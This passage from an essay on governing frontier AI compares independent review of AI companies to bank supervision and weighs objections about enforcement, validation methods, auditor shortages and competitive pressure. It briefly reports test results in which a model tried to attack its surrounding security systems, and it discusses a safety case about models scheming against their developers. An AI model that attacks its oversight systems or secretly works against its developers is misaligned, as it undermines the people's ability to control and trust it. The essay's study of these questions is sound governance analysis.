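No AI company has a supervisor with a bank examiner's access and powers. Without one, a company can adopt every requirement in the table and drop them all the next year. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision began by agreement among banks. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and suspended or expelled those that failed. But expulsion presumably hurt a bank badly, because other banks and depositors would stop trusting it. AI companies do not depend on one another in that way, so a similar agreement would need some other penalty.

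Supervisors also don't always use their powers. FINMA had been worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed. A supervisor would make internal reviewers more secure, but the reviewers would still have to find the problem and report it.

A second objection is that nobody has settled how to validate a frontier model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, reports that laws and voluntary commitments call for risk assessments but leave the methods largely undefined, and that the established methods of other industries have limited use for frontier AI. Two competent tests can also rank the same two models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of cases, and Astra never did. But Mint reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than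 Sol to carry out simulated attacks on software suppliers.

Both results may be right, because the tests put the models in different situations. A bank would eventually learn which of two loan-loss forecasts was better, while an AI company may never see the situation that would settle the matter, or may see it only in a disaster. Even without an agreed method for proving a safety argument, competent reviewers can find weaknesses in one. When outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developers), they found important gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) attributes these to the state of the field and not to this company in particular. The review doesn't show that reviewers would find the worst weaknesses in a safety argument.

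There are also few qualified people outside the teams that build the models. Schuett noted in 2023 that hardly anyone seemed to have expertise in both AI and internal audit, and suggested training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. Stricter rules on shares and waiting periods would shrink the pool further, at least at first. A company could apply the strictest rules only to the people who sign the conclusions, and let experts with disclosed conflicts of interest help with the technical work. This is similar to letting a bank's developers run some validation tests while an independent validator reviews them.

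The most difficult objection is that companies compete on speed. A company that waits for its reviewers may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and the public may be no safer. According to Axios, Anthropic insisted in August that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, and OpenAI announced its pause a few days later.

Schuett replies that caution can pay, citing a $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value after Google's chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. OpenAI also paused for two weeks and still prepared to release Astra by 1 September. But reviewers of a really dangerous model would need longer delays, which would cost more.

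Some of the requirements, however, would take only hours: publishing who decides, recording objections and explaining overrides. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company could publish who decides without revealing anything about its models' capabilities. If executives think a rival's release justifies overruling a reviewer, they can ask the board to approve the override, as Anthropic's policy requires in some cases. The company could still release the model, but its directors would know that they had accepted a danger because of a competitor.
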